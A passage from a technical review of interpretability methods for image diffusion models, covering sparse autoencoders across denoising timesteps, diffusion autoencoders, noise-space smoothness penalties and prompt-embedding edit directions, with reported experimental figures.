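ĥ = b + s_1·f_1 + s_2·f_2 + … + s_m·f_m

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a learned matrix and b a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the features f_i, each multiplied by its coefficient s_i. Training adjusts the matrix, the offset and the features to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on large coefficients.

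An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, but an SAE usually has more features than the activation has numbers. Four times as many is common, which gives 5,120 features for 1,280 numbers. Researchers use the extra features because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as only a few appear at once.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the network uses them to represent three equally common concepts that never appear together: "dog" at (1, 0), "car" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" at (−0.5, −0.87). PCA can return only two perpendicular directions, and because the activations vary equally in every direction, any perpendicular pair fits equally well. A dictionary of three features can contain all three vectors and describe each activation with one nonzero coefficient.

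Training doesn't guarantee this result, because it rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not a person would recognise those features. Two concepts that nearly always occur together, such as a smile and raised cheeks, may share a feature.

### Reusing a dictionary from one step

The simplest approach is to ignore the denoising step during training. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four steps. They generated images from 1.5 million captions, using a single step per image, and recorded the change that each of four cross-attention blocks in the U-Net made to the activations, which gave 384 million vectors per block.

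They then applied the dictionaries, without further training, to four-step SDXL Turbo and standard 20-step Stable Diffusion XL. The dictionaries explained a high share of the variance throughout. The coefficients at neighbouring steps soon became very similar and remained so for most of the generation.

Coefficients that are similar at neighbouring steps can still change a lot over many steps. If the cosine similarity between neighbouring steps were always 0.97, the coefficient vector would turn by about 14 degrees per step. After seven turns in the same direction, the first and last steps could have no active features in common.

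Surkov and colleagues edited images by adding a feature's vector at chosen locations. Stable Diffusion XL uses guidance, which runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the results, so adding a "tiger texture" feature to both runs cancelled its effect. The edit worked best when they added the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

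They also applied features during different parts of a 25-step generation. Editing throughout changed the image drastically, while starting later preserved more of the original. Features from a late block, which mostly affects colour and texture, took effect later than features from an early block that controls composition. Edits at the U-Net's bottleneck had only subtle effects in SDXL Turbo, although h-space editing relies on the bottleneck in other models.

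To measure how well features control the image, they built an editing test from 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes. They generated both images from the same noise, then removed some of the bunny's features during its generation and added some of the pig's. For the same amount of change to the image, transferring SAE features matched the new prompt better than transferring individual neurons or whole activations in eight of nine types of edit, all except deleting objects. Transferring whole activations was still a strong alternative, and SAE edits approached its results as more features were transferred.

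### A separate dictionary for each timestep

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate dictionaries for the start, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 DDIM steps. To name the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts and had image-recognition software outline the objects. A feature received an object's name if the overlap between the area where it was active and the area inside the object's outline was more than half of their combined area.

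Features from the first step already predicted roughly where objects would appear, even though the predicted clean image still showed nothing recognisable. At the bottleneck, the predicted and actual outlines had an overlap score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Under DDIM, the starting noise and the prompt determine the layout, and this result shows that some of that layout is visible in the activations before the first step is complete.

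The features also became more specific over time. The average similarity between the object names attached to one feature rose from 0.588 at the start to 0.664 at the end, while the similarity between the names attached to different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344.

Tinaz and colleagues then steered images with features at the bottleneck. To place an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. To change the style or setting, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, paintings or beaches, across the whole image.

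| Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appeared in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Image moved closer to the chosen style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in similarity to the style | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Perceptual change caused by the style edit | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Only early edits reliably placed objects. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended look, and late ones changed little except fine texture. The success rates for style are less impressive than they seem because any increase in similarity counted as a success, so an edit with random effects might pass about half the time.

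The stages are also hard to compare. The researchers made the early object edits ten times as strong as the middle ones. For style, they chose features from the middle dictionary and then looked for features with similar names in the other two, so an early style edit might have failed because they picked the wrong feature.

Sammani and colleagues found that a prompt must introduce a style early, while these style edits worked best in the middle steps. Much of this discrepancy may come from different standards of success. A prompt switch counted as successful only if a vision-language model recognised the style in the finished image, which is harder to achieve than the small increase in similarity required of the edits.

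Separate dictionaries can't track a feature across steps. Feature 524 in the middle dictionary responds to sea and sand, but feature 524 in the late dictionary comes from a separate training run and may have nothing to do with beaches. Matching features by name helps only if the names are accurate.

### One dictionary for all the steps

A single dictionary for the whole generation would give each feature a fixed identity. Cywiński and Deja used one in SAeUron, a 2025 method for removing unwanted concepts from images. Lei and Yao (2026) explain in *SharedSAE* that SAeUron pools activations from one block across the denoising steps but does not give the SAE the timestep. The encoder must therefore apply the same rule to activations from nearly pure noise and from an almost finished image.

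SAeUron finds the features for a concept by comparing images that show it with images that don't. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, gives the score for feature i as

score_i = μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

where μ_i is the feature's average activation over a set of images. A high score means that the feature accounts for a larger share of all activation when the concept is present. SAeUron removes the concept by multiplying the highest-scoring features by negative numbers, and it searches for the best number of features and the best strength by generating test images.

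Baker tested this procedure on 20 kinds of object. It removed the chosen object from 93.7% of images, and a classifier still recognised the objects in 98.3% of the other images. But the test used dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues had trained on one-step generations. The results therefore support SAeUron's way of choosing features, but they don't show how well a dictionary works when it is trained on activations pooled from many steps.

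TIDE, which Huang and colleagues designed for diffusion transformers, rescales and shifts each activation by amounts that depend on the timestep before the SAE encodes it. This can compensate for overall changes in the activations as the noise falls, so the same feature can apply at different noise levels.

Lei and Yao's own design, SharedSAE, uses one dictionary for four blocks of Stable Diffusion XL as well as all 50 steps. The dictionary has 10,240 features, of which 20 are active at a time. Leaving out the fixed offsets, the encoder computes

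u = E · A_b(h) + φ_t + φ_{b,t}

and keeps the 20 largest positive numbers in u. The adapter A_b adjusts the activations from block b so that all four blocks can share the encoder matrix E. The vector φ_t raises or lowers each feature's score according to the timestep, and φ_{b,t} adds a small correction for the particular block.

In Lei and Yao's tests, SharedSAE left 40% of the variance unexplained on 50-step generations, while separate one-step dictionaries of the kind that Surkov and colleagues trained left 49% unexplained on one-step generations. These figures are not directly comparable because the number of steps differed. SharedSAE needed 28.1 million parameters, compared with 104.9 million for the separate dictionaries.

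Using the shared dictionary, Lei and Yao also found that a concept often doesn't keep the same features across the steps. They compared the five features that best represented a concept at later timesteps with the five at the initial timestep. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the generation, and it also fell in the other three. For concepts such as "train" and "horse", some features in the earliest block faded while others in the last block grew stronger. The earliest block's share of the concept's total activation generally declined, while the shares of the bottleneck and the last block grew.

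Using the same set of features at every timestep therefore does not ensure that a concept stays with the same feature. Part of the turnover could come from SharedSAE itself, since φ_t makes some features more likely to be among the 20 at certain timesteps, whatever the image contains. But removing the time-dependent parts barely changed another measure of stability. When Lei and Yao chose features from a different range of steps, the overlap was 0.735 with these parts and 0.720 without them.

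The choice of features also depends on the starting noise. Lei and Yao selected ten features for each of eight objects, then repeated the selection with new random seeds. The overlap score was 0.525, which corresponds to roughly seven shared features out of ten. For the one-step dictionaries it was 0.737, or between eight and nine shared features. Lei and Yao suggest that random differences build up over the 50 steps.

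A concept that moves between features can still be removed if the edit covers enough of those features. Lei and Yao tested 139 prompts whose images a nudity detector had flagged. After they suppressed ten features in each block, the detector flagged the image from only one prompt. Removing other concepts sometimes had side effects. Suppressing "horse" could replace the horse with a person of similar outline, and removing a green truck left the background green where the truck had been.

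### Connecting features with named concepts

Researchers often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *CASL* argues that this works better for text, where individual words provide clear labels, than for images. Smiling changes the mouth, cheeks, eyes and shape of the face together, so a feature that responds to smiling faces might represent any of these changes or a mixture of them.

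The method in *CASL* starts with a named concept and looks for features that can produce it. It first trains an SAE on bottleneck activations, then freezes it and learns a linear map from the coefficients z to an edit:

Δh = W · z + b

This map is trained with the same kind of text-based loss that Asyrp uses. The features with the largest weights in W are the candidates for the concept.

For faces, the dictionary had 65,536 features. The researchers trained classifiers to detect five attributes from just a few of them. With only the top feature, accuracy was 66% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 16 features, accuracy ranged from 82% for a big nose to 99% for smiling. So even with labels to guide the search, a concept was usually spread over several features.

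Edits were most precise when they used only one feature. *CASL* measures precision by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others. For smiling, this ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.20 for Asyrp, but each score came from only 32 images and both had standard deviations above 2.

These features cover only timesteps 999 to 500, so the results don't show whether a smile feature keeps its meaning in the second half of generation. The method also did poorly when Baker applied it to everyday objects in SDXL Turbo. It removed the chosen object from at most 46% of images, and attempts to add an object changed the classifier's scores for other objects more than its score for the intended one. Baker points out that the model and the concepts were very different from those in the original work.

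Baker's own method, ESSI, compares activations inside and outside an object in the same image, so that the background doesn't influence the choice of features. It then finds the smallest set of features that still separates the object from its surroundings. With a strength found by search, it removed objects from 82.7% of images and left 99.5% of the other objects recognisable. Selecting the features took about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search. Since Baker collected the activations in a single step, these results also don't show whether the chosen features would last through a longer generation.

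### Training on what changes between steps

Yeung and colleagues treat the activations from the whole generation as one object, so that each feature describes a path through time. The obvious way to do this is to join the activations from all the steps into one long vector and train an SAE on it. But much of each activation carries over from the previous step, and the SAE would use most of its features to describe this repeated content. Their residualized temporal SAE, or ReSAE, removes the predictable part first:

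1. Save the bottleneck activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps. Each of the 64 locations gives a sequence a_0, a_1, …, a_5 of vectors with 1280 numbers.
2. Put the activations on a common scale, then fit a linear prediction of each one from the one before it, W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i. Fit a separate prediction for each location.
3. Keep a_0, and replace every later activation with what the prediction missed: r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i).
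4. Join a_0, r_1, …, r_5 into a vector of 7,680 numbers, and train an SAE on these vectors. It has 3,840 features, with about 50 active for each sequence.
5. Turn each feature back into a path of activations. If u_i is the feature's part for step i, the path is φ_0 = u_0 and φ_i = W_i · φ_{i−1} + u_i.

The fitted predictions explained 66.5% of the variance in the later activations. Simply assuming no change from the previous activation explained 57.4%.

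To see why subtracting the predictions matters, suppose an activation is a single number, and each step keeps 90% of the previous value. If a concept adds 1 at the second of the six saved steps, its effect on the activations is

0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66

After subtracting the predictions, it is

0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

If an SAE trained on the raw activations missed this concept, its total squared error would be about 3.4, compared with 1 for missing a concept that adds 1 at the last step. Training on raw activations therefore favours concepts that appear early and persist. With ReSAE, missing either concept gives an error of 1.

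The conversion in step 3 is reversible, so it discards no information. It only changes how training counts errors. Yeung and colleagues show that ReSAE's loss equals

(a − â)ᵀ M (a − â)

where a is the full sequence of activations, â is its reconstruction, and M is a matrix built from the fitted predictions. An SAE trained on raw sequences has the same form of loss, but its M ignores the connections between steps.

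As expected, ReSAE's features were more concentrated in time. About 64% of them had at least three-fifths of their activity at a single transition between saved steps, compared with 4% for the SAE trained on raw sequences. These figures measure activity after subtracting the linear predictions, which favours ReSAE. The gap was smaller when activity was measured by plain differences between steps, at 59% against 37%.

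### The prompt-switch test

To test whether ReSAE reveals when a change happened, Yeung and colleagues introduced changes at known times. They took 290 prompt pairs from Surkov and colleagues' editing test, such as one that turns a cat into a tiger. For each pair, they generated one image from the first prompt, then four more from the same noise, each switching to the second prompt at a different step (9, 19, 29 or 39).

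This gave 1,160 examples. For each one, the researchers subtracted the SAE coefficients of the original generation from those of the switched one and averaged the difference over the edited object. They then trained a linear classifier to predict which of the four switch times they had used, so chance accuracy was 0.25. They compared ReSAE with three other designs that had similar numbers of active features.

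| Measure | ReSAE | Raw sequences | Separate dictionary per timestep | One dictionary, pooled timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch time, all features | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Switch time, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Variance explained, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Variance explained, unpredicted changes | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

ReSAE identified the switch time more often than the SAE trained on raw sequences, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Its errors accumulate because an error at one transition carries into every later activation.

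The separate dictionaries, which also trained on the unpredicted changes, did best when the classifier could use all their features. Each of their features belongs to one timestep, so the list of changed features is enough to identify when the switch happened. They lost this advantage when the classifier could use only five features. They also can't track one feature across timesteps, which is the purpose of ReSAE.

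A classifier that used the activations directly, without an SAE, scored 0.51 to 0.53, so ReSAE loses some of the timing information in the activations. Some of that information is in the size of the change, because early switches alter the image more. When Yeung and colleagues scaled all the differences to the same length, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54, while the raw-sequence SAE's fell to 0.27. ReSAE's result therefore depends on which features change, not only on how much they change.

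Dictionary size also matters. With 1,920 features, ReSAE scored 0.51 and the raw-sequence SAE scored 0.32. With 15,360 features, they scored 0.35 and 0.33, a difference small enough to be due to chance, though ReSAE kept a lead at that size when the classifier used only five features. The usual argument for large dictionaries gives no reason to expect ReSAE's score to drop like this as the dictionary grows.

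#### Reading the time from five features

The researchers also estimated the switch time without a classifier. They took the five features whose coefficients changed most and calculated

E_i = Σ_k |Δs_k| · ρ_{k,i}

Here Δs_k is the change in feature k's coefficient, and ρ_{k,i} measures how active that feature is at transition i. The estimated time is the first transition at which E_i reaches half its maximum.

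ReSAE assigned the switch to the correct transition in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on raw sequences, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. As a check, the researchers used the second prompt from the beginning, and ReSAE correctly assigned 260 of the 290 changes to the first transition.

The 60% may be somewhat too high. Yeung and colleagues had planned a different analysis, which weighted the five features by their importance to the classifier. In that analysis, ReSAE was correct in 36% of cases, against 25% for raw sequences. The size of its lead depends heavily on how the features are chosen and combined.

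#### A test on a transformer

Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiment on a diffusion transformer that generates images from category labels. They changed the label at one of three times and compared ReSAE with an SAE they built, modeled on TIDE. With five features, ReSAE identified the time of the change in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style SAE in 54%. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%.

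However, the size of the change alone identified the time in about 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the TIDE-style SAE. After the researchers removed this clue, the two did about equally well using five features, but ReSAE still did much better using all features. The result suggests that the method doesn't depend on a U-Net, but this test is less informative about individual features than the prompt test.

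### Timing without meaning

Knowing when a feature becomes active doesn't reveal what it represents. Yeung and colleagues tried to use five features to distinguish nine types of edit, such as changing an object, its colour or the background. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ReSAE scored 0.51 and the SAE trained on raw sequences scored 0.55. The activations themselves scored only 0.57, so the bottleneck may contain little information about the type of edit.

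The images that most activate a feature can also make features seem clearer than they are. Yeung and colleagues used a fixed rule to select eight late ReSAE features. Only one, which responds most to necklaces on display busts, had six top images that all showed the same kind of object. Six of the eight were active mostly along the edges of the image.

Steering tests provide little evidence that ReSAE's features control the image better than other methods. The researchers pushed each image towards a new prompt and measured how much more similar the image became to that prompt at a fixed level of distortion. The gain was 0.337 with ReSAE and 0.319 with a method that adds the average difference in activations and uses no dictionary. The uncertainty in both figures was far larger than the gap between them. These edits also combined many features, so they didn't test what any single feature causes.

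Both experiments covered only one layer in each model. In SharedSAE, activity linked to a concept shifted from an early block towards the bottleneck and later blocks as denoising went on. A feature that appears at the bottleneck halfway through generation may therefore represent a concept that was already present elsewhere in the network.

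## Can a compact, meaningful code be added to a diffusion model?

A StyleGAN user edits an image by changing a single 512-number code that feeds every layer. A diffusion model could work similarly if its denoiser received one fixed vector at every timestep. The activations would still change between timesteps, but the user would no longer have to track them. Ordinary training does not produce such a vector, and *DiffSDA* (2025) notes that diffusion models are not inherently designed to learn meaningful representations.

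Some researchers therefore train an encoder to supply the vector. Others look for directions in the prompt, which text-to-image models already receive at every step. One can also keep x_T as the code and retrain the denoiser to make the noise space smoother.

### Diffusion autoencoders

In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) first showed a weakness of x_T by inverting pairs of face photographs with DDIM and blending the resulting noise arrays. The images generated from the blends kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. Song and colleagues had obtained better blends, but from randomly drawn noise, which contains no inversion errors.

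The remedy splits the code in two. A vector of 512 numbers, z_sem, describes the content of the image, and x_T holds the remaining detail. The method has four steps:

1. An encoder, built like the first half of the U-Net, turns a clean image into z_sem.
2. A program adds noise to the image as in ordinary training. The denoiser receives x_t, t and z_sem, and predicts the noise.
3. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the usual squared error, without any labels.
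4. After training, DDIM inversion with z_sem held fixed finds the x_T that belongs to a given image.

Layers throughout the U-Net combine the code with the timestep like this:

output = z_s · (t_s · norm(h) + t_b)

Here norm(h) stands for the layer's normalised activations. The scale t_s and the shift t_b depend on the timestep, and z_s is a scale for each channel that depends on z_sem. StyleGAN's styles work in much the same way. Since z_s does not depend on t, a code that doubles a channel doubles it at every step. The channel's role may still change as the noise falls, so the same code may have different effects at different steps.

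A vector of 512 numbers cannot hold all the detail of an image with 49,152 values, so the encoder has to keep what helps denoising most. When Preechakul and colleagues fixed z_sem and drew new x_T arrays, only small details changed, such as the pattern of the hair, while a new z_sem produced a different person.

They then trained the model on one collection of faces and reconstructed 30,000 photographs from another, at 128 by 128 pixels.

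| Code | Numbers | Structural similarity (higher is better) | Perceptual distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, W | 512 | 0.677 | 0.168 |
| StyleGAN2, W+ | 7,168 | 0.827 | 0.114 |
| DDIM, x_T | 49,152 | 0.917 | 0.063 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, z_sem with random x_T | 512 | 0.677 | 0.073 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, z_sem and x_T | 49,664 | 0.991 | 0.011 |

z_sem has the same number of values as W, reproduces the image's structure equally well, and comes much closer to the original perceptually. Adding the matching x_T makes the copy almost exact. The comparison with StyleGAN2 is a little rough because StyleGAN2's images started at 256 by 256 pixels and were then shrunk.

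#### Directions in the code

Preechakul and colleagues used InterFaceGAN's basic method to find attribute directions. They fitted a linear classifier to labelled codes, then moved z_sem along the classifier's weight vector w and kept x_T fixed. Over 40 facial attributes, the classifiers scored an average of 0.92 with z_sem and 0.89 with StyleGAN's W, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With z_sem, eyeglasses scored 1.00 and big lips scored lowest, at 0.73.

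A fixed step along w would change some faces too much and others too little. The researchers therefore chose a separate strength for each image:

s = (m − b − w·z) / (w·w)

In this formula, z is the normalised code, b is the classifier's offset, and m is the median score of real photographs with the attribute. Every edited code has the score m.

A face-recognition network then compared each person's face before and after the edit. For smiling, the similarity was 0.82 with z_sem and 0.79 with W. The gap was wider for age (0.89 against 0.70) and gender (0.62 against 0.42). Preechakul and colleagues attribute part of z_sem's advantage to StyleGAN's poor inversion, which alters the person before any edit. Unlike Haas and colleagues in h-space, they did not measure how an edit to one attribute changes the others. The results show that z_sem has working directions, but not how well disentangled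 they are.

The new model also blended photographs more smoothly than DDIM. Across 200 pairs, *Diffusion Autoencoders* reports a perceptual path length of 614 for the new model and 2,634 for DDIM. Faces changed gradually in pose, background and features, and the endpoints, unlike StyleGAN's, matched the real photographs.

#### Costs and limits

The encoder needs an existing image, so it cannot supply a code for generating a new image. Preechakul and colleagues trained a second, smaller diffusion model to generate z_sem. This model also works in steps, but it finishes before the image model starts, so the image denoiser still receives a fixed code. Their method had a lower FID than DDIM in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four datasets at 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. The exception was the horse dataset at 100 steps, where their method scored 6.71 and DDIM scored 5.97.

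The code also speeds up denoising. Because the denoiser has information about the content from the first step, its predicted clean image resembles the final one much sooner. With 20 steps, the autoencoder reconstructed photographs better than DDIM with 100 (a perceptual distance of 0.050 against 0.063).

One vector for the whole image is less suitable for tasks that depend on precise location. Users also can't restrict an edit to coarse or fine features by choosing layers, as they can in StyleGAN. If a photograph is unlike the training data, the model can still reproduce it, but z_sem may no longer be interpretable. For example, when a face model encoded a horse, x_T contained visible details of the horse. The largest practical drawback is that the method requires training a new model, so it does not supply a code for an existing diffusion model.

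### Training a smoother noise space

Hahm and colleagues add no encoder. Their penalty, as described earlier, discourages uneven stretching in the map from x_t to the bottleneck. Its formula is

L_iso = average of Tr(R²) / (average of Tr(R))²

Here J is the Jacobian of the map, and R is JᵀJ adjusted for the curvature of the noise shell. Tr is the trace, which equals the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of R is the square of the factor by which the map stretches distances along the corresponding eigenvector.

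If two directions both have an eigenvalue of 1, the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If their eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, it is 3.62/4, or about 0.91. Doubling both eigenvalues doesn't change the penalty, so it measures only how uneven the stretching is. Hahm and colleagues estimate the traces from random vectors. Each product of the Jacobian and a vector takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 203 seconds to compute the full matrix.

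The map cannot stretch every direction equally. The bottleneck in their face model has a sixth as many numbers as the image, so at least five-sixths of the directions in x_t have no effect on it to first order. The penalty can only even out the stretching in the remaining directions.

Training with the penalty shortened perceptual paths in all five models they tested, at a small cost in image quality.

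| Model | Path length, before | Path length, after | FID, before | FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 126 | 101 | 10.19 | 10.50 |
| Churches | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.56 | 12.10 |
| Bedrooms | 4,515 | 3,809 | 11.95 | 12.02 |
| Faces | 648 | 455 | 15.89 | 16.18 |
| Faces, latent diffusion | 439 | 397 | 10.79 | 11.46 |

These path lengths are not comparable with those of the diffusion autoencoder, which come from other images and another similarity network.

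Linear separability, the measure that Karras and colleagues devised for StyleGAN, improved from 1.91 to 1.51 for the first face model. Hahm and colleagues used only 1,000 images and also allowed curved boundaries, so this score isn't comparable to StyleGAN's 3.79. In sample images, combining an age direction and a gender direction produced a young man and an old woman with the retrained model, but not with the original.

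They apply the penalty only to the noisier half of the timesteps, where x_t lies close to a spherical shell. Both the timing of the penalty and its treatment of the shell's geometry affect image quality. In a version that ignored the shell's curvature, the face model's FID was 24.07 with the penalty at every timestep and 16.60 with it on the noisier half alone. StyleGAN2's own path-length penalty also did worse in the same model, with a path length of 552 and an FID of 20.04.

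#### Smooth Diffusion

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Diffusion*, adapted StyleGAN2's penalty to Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wanted a change of fixed size in the noise to produce a change of fixed size in the image. Since training covers one timestep at a time, they apply the condition to the predicted clean image P_t:

L_smooth = average of (√(1 − α_t) · ‖Jᵀu‖ − a)²

J is the Jacobian from the added noise to P_t, u is a random image direction of length 1, and a is a running average of the first term. The penalty is zero only if the noise affects every image direction equally strongly. The full training loss is the usual denoising error plus λ · L_smooth.

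The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining all the weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. At their rank of 8, LoRA trains 20,480 numbers for a layer with 1280 inputs and 1280 outputs, instead of about 1.6 million.

To measure smoothness, they took 500 prompts and two noise arrays for each, and generated nine images between the two endpoints. They calculated the pixel distance between each pair of neighbouring images, then the standard deviation of these distances. A score of zero means every step changes the pixels by the same amount.

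| Model | Unevenness | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38.63 | 12.70 |
| λ = 0.1 | 24.23 | 12.15 |
| λ = 1 | 16.54 | 12.11 |
| λ = 10 | 11.51 | 17.44 |
| All weights trained | 11.52 | 27.27 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that smoothness and image quality can improve together. However, the FID is almost the same at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so the small gain over the original may come from the extra training on selected images. Stronger smoothing clearly damages the output, as we should expect, because the noise and the image array have the same number of dimensions. A map that met the condition exactly everywhere could only rotate, reflect, shift and rescale the noise, so its output would still be noise.

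The smoothness score is also a poor measure of meaning. A cross-fade between two photographs would get a perfect score of zero because it changes the pixels by the same amount at each step. Inversion provides more useful evidence. The average squared error of plain DDIM inversion fell from 0.176 to 0.109, so the smoother model is less sensitive to approximation errors. With null-text inversion, which also fits an extra text vector at every step, the error barely changed (0.0156 against 0.0153).

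Both penalties make the noise space easier to move through, but neither assigns a concept to any direction, so a researcher still has to find and name the directions afterwards.

### The prompt as a reusable code

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) describes a prompt as selecting a distribution of images, and the random starting noise determines which one is generated. For example, "an image of an elf" might produce a Christmas helper or an immortal warrior. The text embedding is the same for every starting noise and timestep, so a vector added to it can be reused across them, unlike a vector added to x_t.

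Changing the prompt is a coarse way to edit an image, since a small change in wording can alter the whole picture. Several methods are designed to work more like a slider that adjusts one attribute gradually.

Concept Sliders, which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a LoRA adapter for each attribute. The adapter changes the denoiser's weights, and the user sets its strength with one number. Since the denoiser uses the same weights at every timestep, the adapter can act throughout generation. The user has to know which attribute to train for.

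NoiseCLR, by Dalva and Yanardag (2024), needs no named attributes. According to Skierś and colleagues, it uses contrastive learning to find directions that it adds at intermediate denoising steps. This favours directions that each have a consistent effect, different from those of the other directions. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) class NoiseCLR's vectors as reusable, but note that the method requires training and that a person must look at the images to name each direction.

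SliderSpace (2025), by Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, automates the choice of sliders. It generates many images of one concept, converts them into CLIP vectors, and runs PCA on the vectors. The leading components define the changes the sliders should make. Each direction needs its own training, so the amount of training rises in proportion to the number of directions.

#### SCALEX: one vector per prompt

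Zeng and colleagues give the model a prompt and record the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, without optimising anything for individual concepts. In ordinary generation these activations were noisy and depended on the timestep, so they added a ready-made adapter that lets Stable Diffusion predict the final image in a single step. They keep the activations from this first prediction and discard the later refinement. The process takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

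The main application is measuring bias. Let h_0 be the vector for a prompt about a doctor, and let h_f and h_m be the vectors for the same prompt with "female" or "male" added. With d as the cosine distance, the score is

Δ = d(h_f, h_0) − d(h_m, h_0)

A positive score means the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. To check the scores, the researchers generated images from the neutral prompts and used CLIP to classify the people in them as men or women. CLIP's labels had matched human labels on 96% of 1,800 images.

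| Profession (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Δ | Images classified as women |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% |

The overall trend supports the method, but the scores do not rank the professions exactly. Doctors scored higher than chefs even though far more of the doctors were women. Rewording the prompts to use "man" and "woman" gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.92 across professions.

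Zeng and colleagues also used the vectors to edit images. Adding the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtracting the one for "a portrait of a man" turned a king, a farmer and a scientist into women. Vectors from the single-step version also worked in unmodified Stable Diffusion, at least in the sample images. The method depends on a bottleneck, and the researchers leave extending it to diffusion transformers for future work.

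#### ELROND: directions from the denoiser's response

Skierś and colleagues look for directions in the embedding of a single word. Their main experiments use Stable Diffusion XL and SDXL-DMD, a faster model trained to imitate it. In both models, each word or word fragment has an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a cat".
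2. Pick two of the images, A and B. Add noise to A and let the denoiser predict a clean image from it.
3. Measure the squared difference between this prediction and B.
4. Calculate how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to reduce the difference. This gives one gradient.
5. Repeat for 10,000 pairs, then apply PCA or a sparse autoencoder to the gradients to obtain directions.
6. To edit an image, add a multiple of one direction to the embedding of "cat" for the whole generation.

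If J is the Jacobian from the embedding to the predicted clean image, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(prediction − B)

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes every difference that the word's embedding cannot control. For the large models, the researchers compute gradients only at t = T, where the embedding affects the prediction most. Almost nothing of A remains at that noise level, so the prediction is close to the average cat. In practice, each gradient therefore describes how B differs from that average.

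They first tested the method on a small model that draws coloured shapes, where they knew how many attributes the conditioning controlled. The method found 3 dimensions for squares and 4 for triangles, both correct. For circles it found 8 instead of 6. The two extra directions seem to be real quirks of the trained model, because they changed the images 6 to 9 times as much as random directions did.

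Stable Diffusion XL has no known correct set of directions to check against, so Skierś and colleagues compared the discovered directions with random vectors of the same length. For cats, the discovered directions changed the images by an average perceptual distance of 0.230, and random vectors by 0.068. Results were similar for the other four concepts. This shows that the model's output is more sensitive to the discovered directions than to random ones, but not that people can name them. A vision-language model judged that the intended attribute was the main difference in 97.7% of image pairs for the sparse-autoencoder version, compared with 94.0% for SliderSpace.

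SDXL-DMD tends to produce repetitive images. Adding random combinations of three directions brought its output closer to the variety of the original model. For cats, the FID between the two models' images was 38.79 without any directions, 21.69 with SliderSpace and 19.94 with ELROND. Directions found in the original model worked slightly better, at 19.72. Forty people preferred ELROND for diversity and creativity. When both methods were given the same amount of compute, ELROND produced more varied images for four concepts, while SliderSpace produced more varied images for cars.

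Some of the directions produce no visible change or only artefacts. A strong edit to one subject can also affect another subject in the same prompt, because the text encoder mixes information between words. And each set of directions comes from one concept, whereas a StyleGAN direction for age applies to the model's whole domain.

#### A straight path that CLIP does not reproduce

Skierś and colleagues argue that SliderSpace's reliance on CLIP is a weakness, since CLIP's space may be organised differently from the diffusion model's. To test this, they generated images along a straight line from the embedding of "Person" to the embedding of "Old person", keeping the noise fixed, and converted each image into a CLIP vector. The images changed smoothly, but their path through CLIP's space was strongly curved.

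They repeated the test on 700 paths between different concepts. The direct distance between the endpoints was only 17% of the path's length, compared with 100% for a straight path, and the average cosine between consecutive steps was −0.47, compared with 1 for a straight path.

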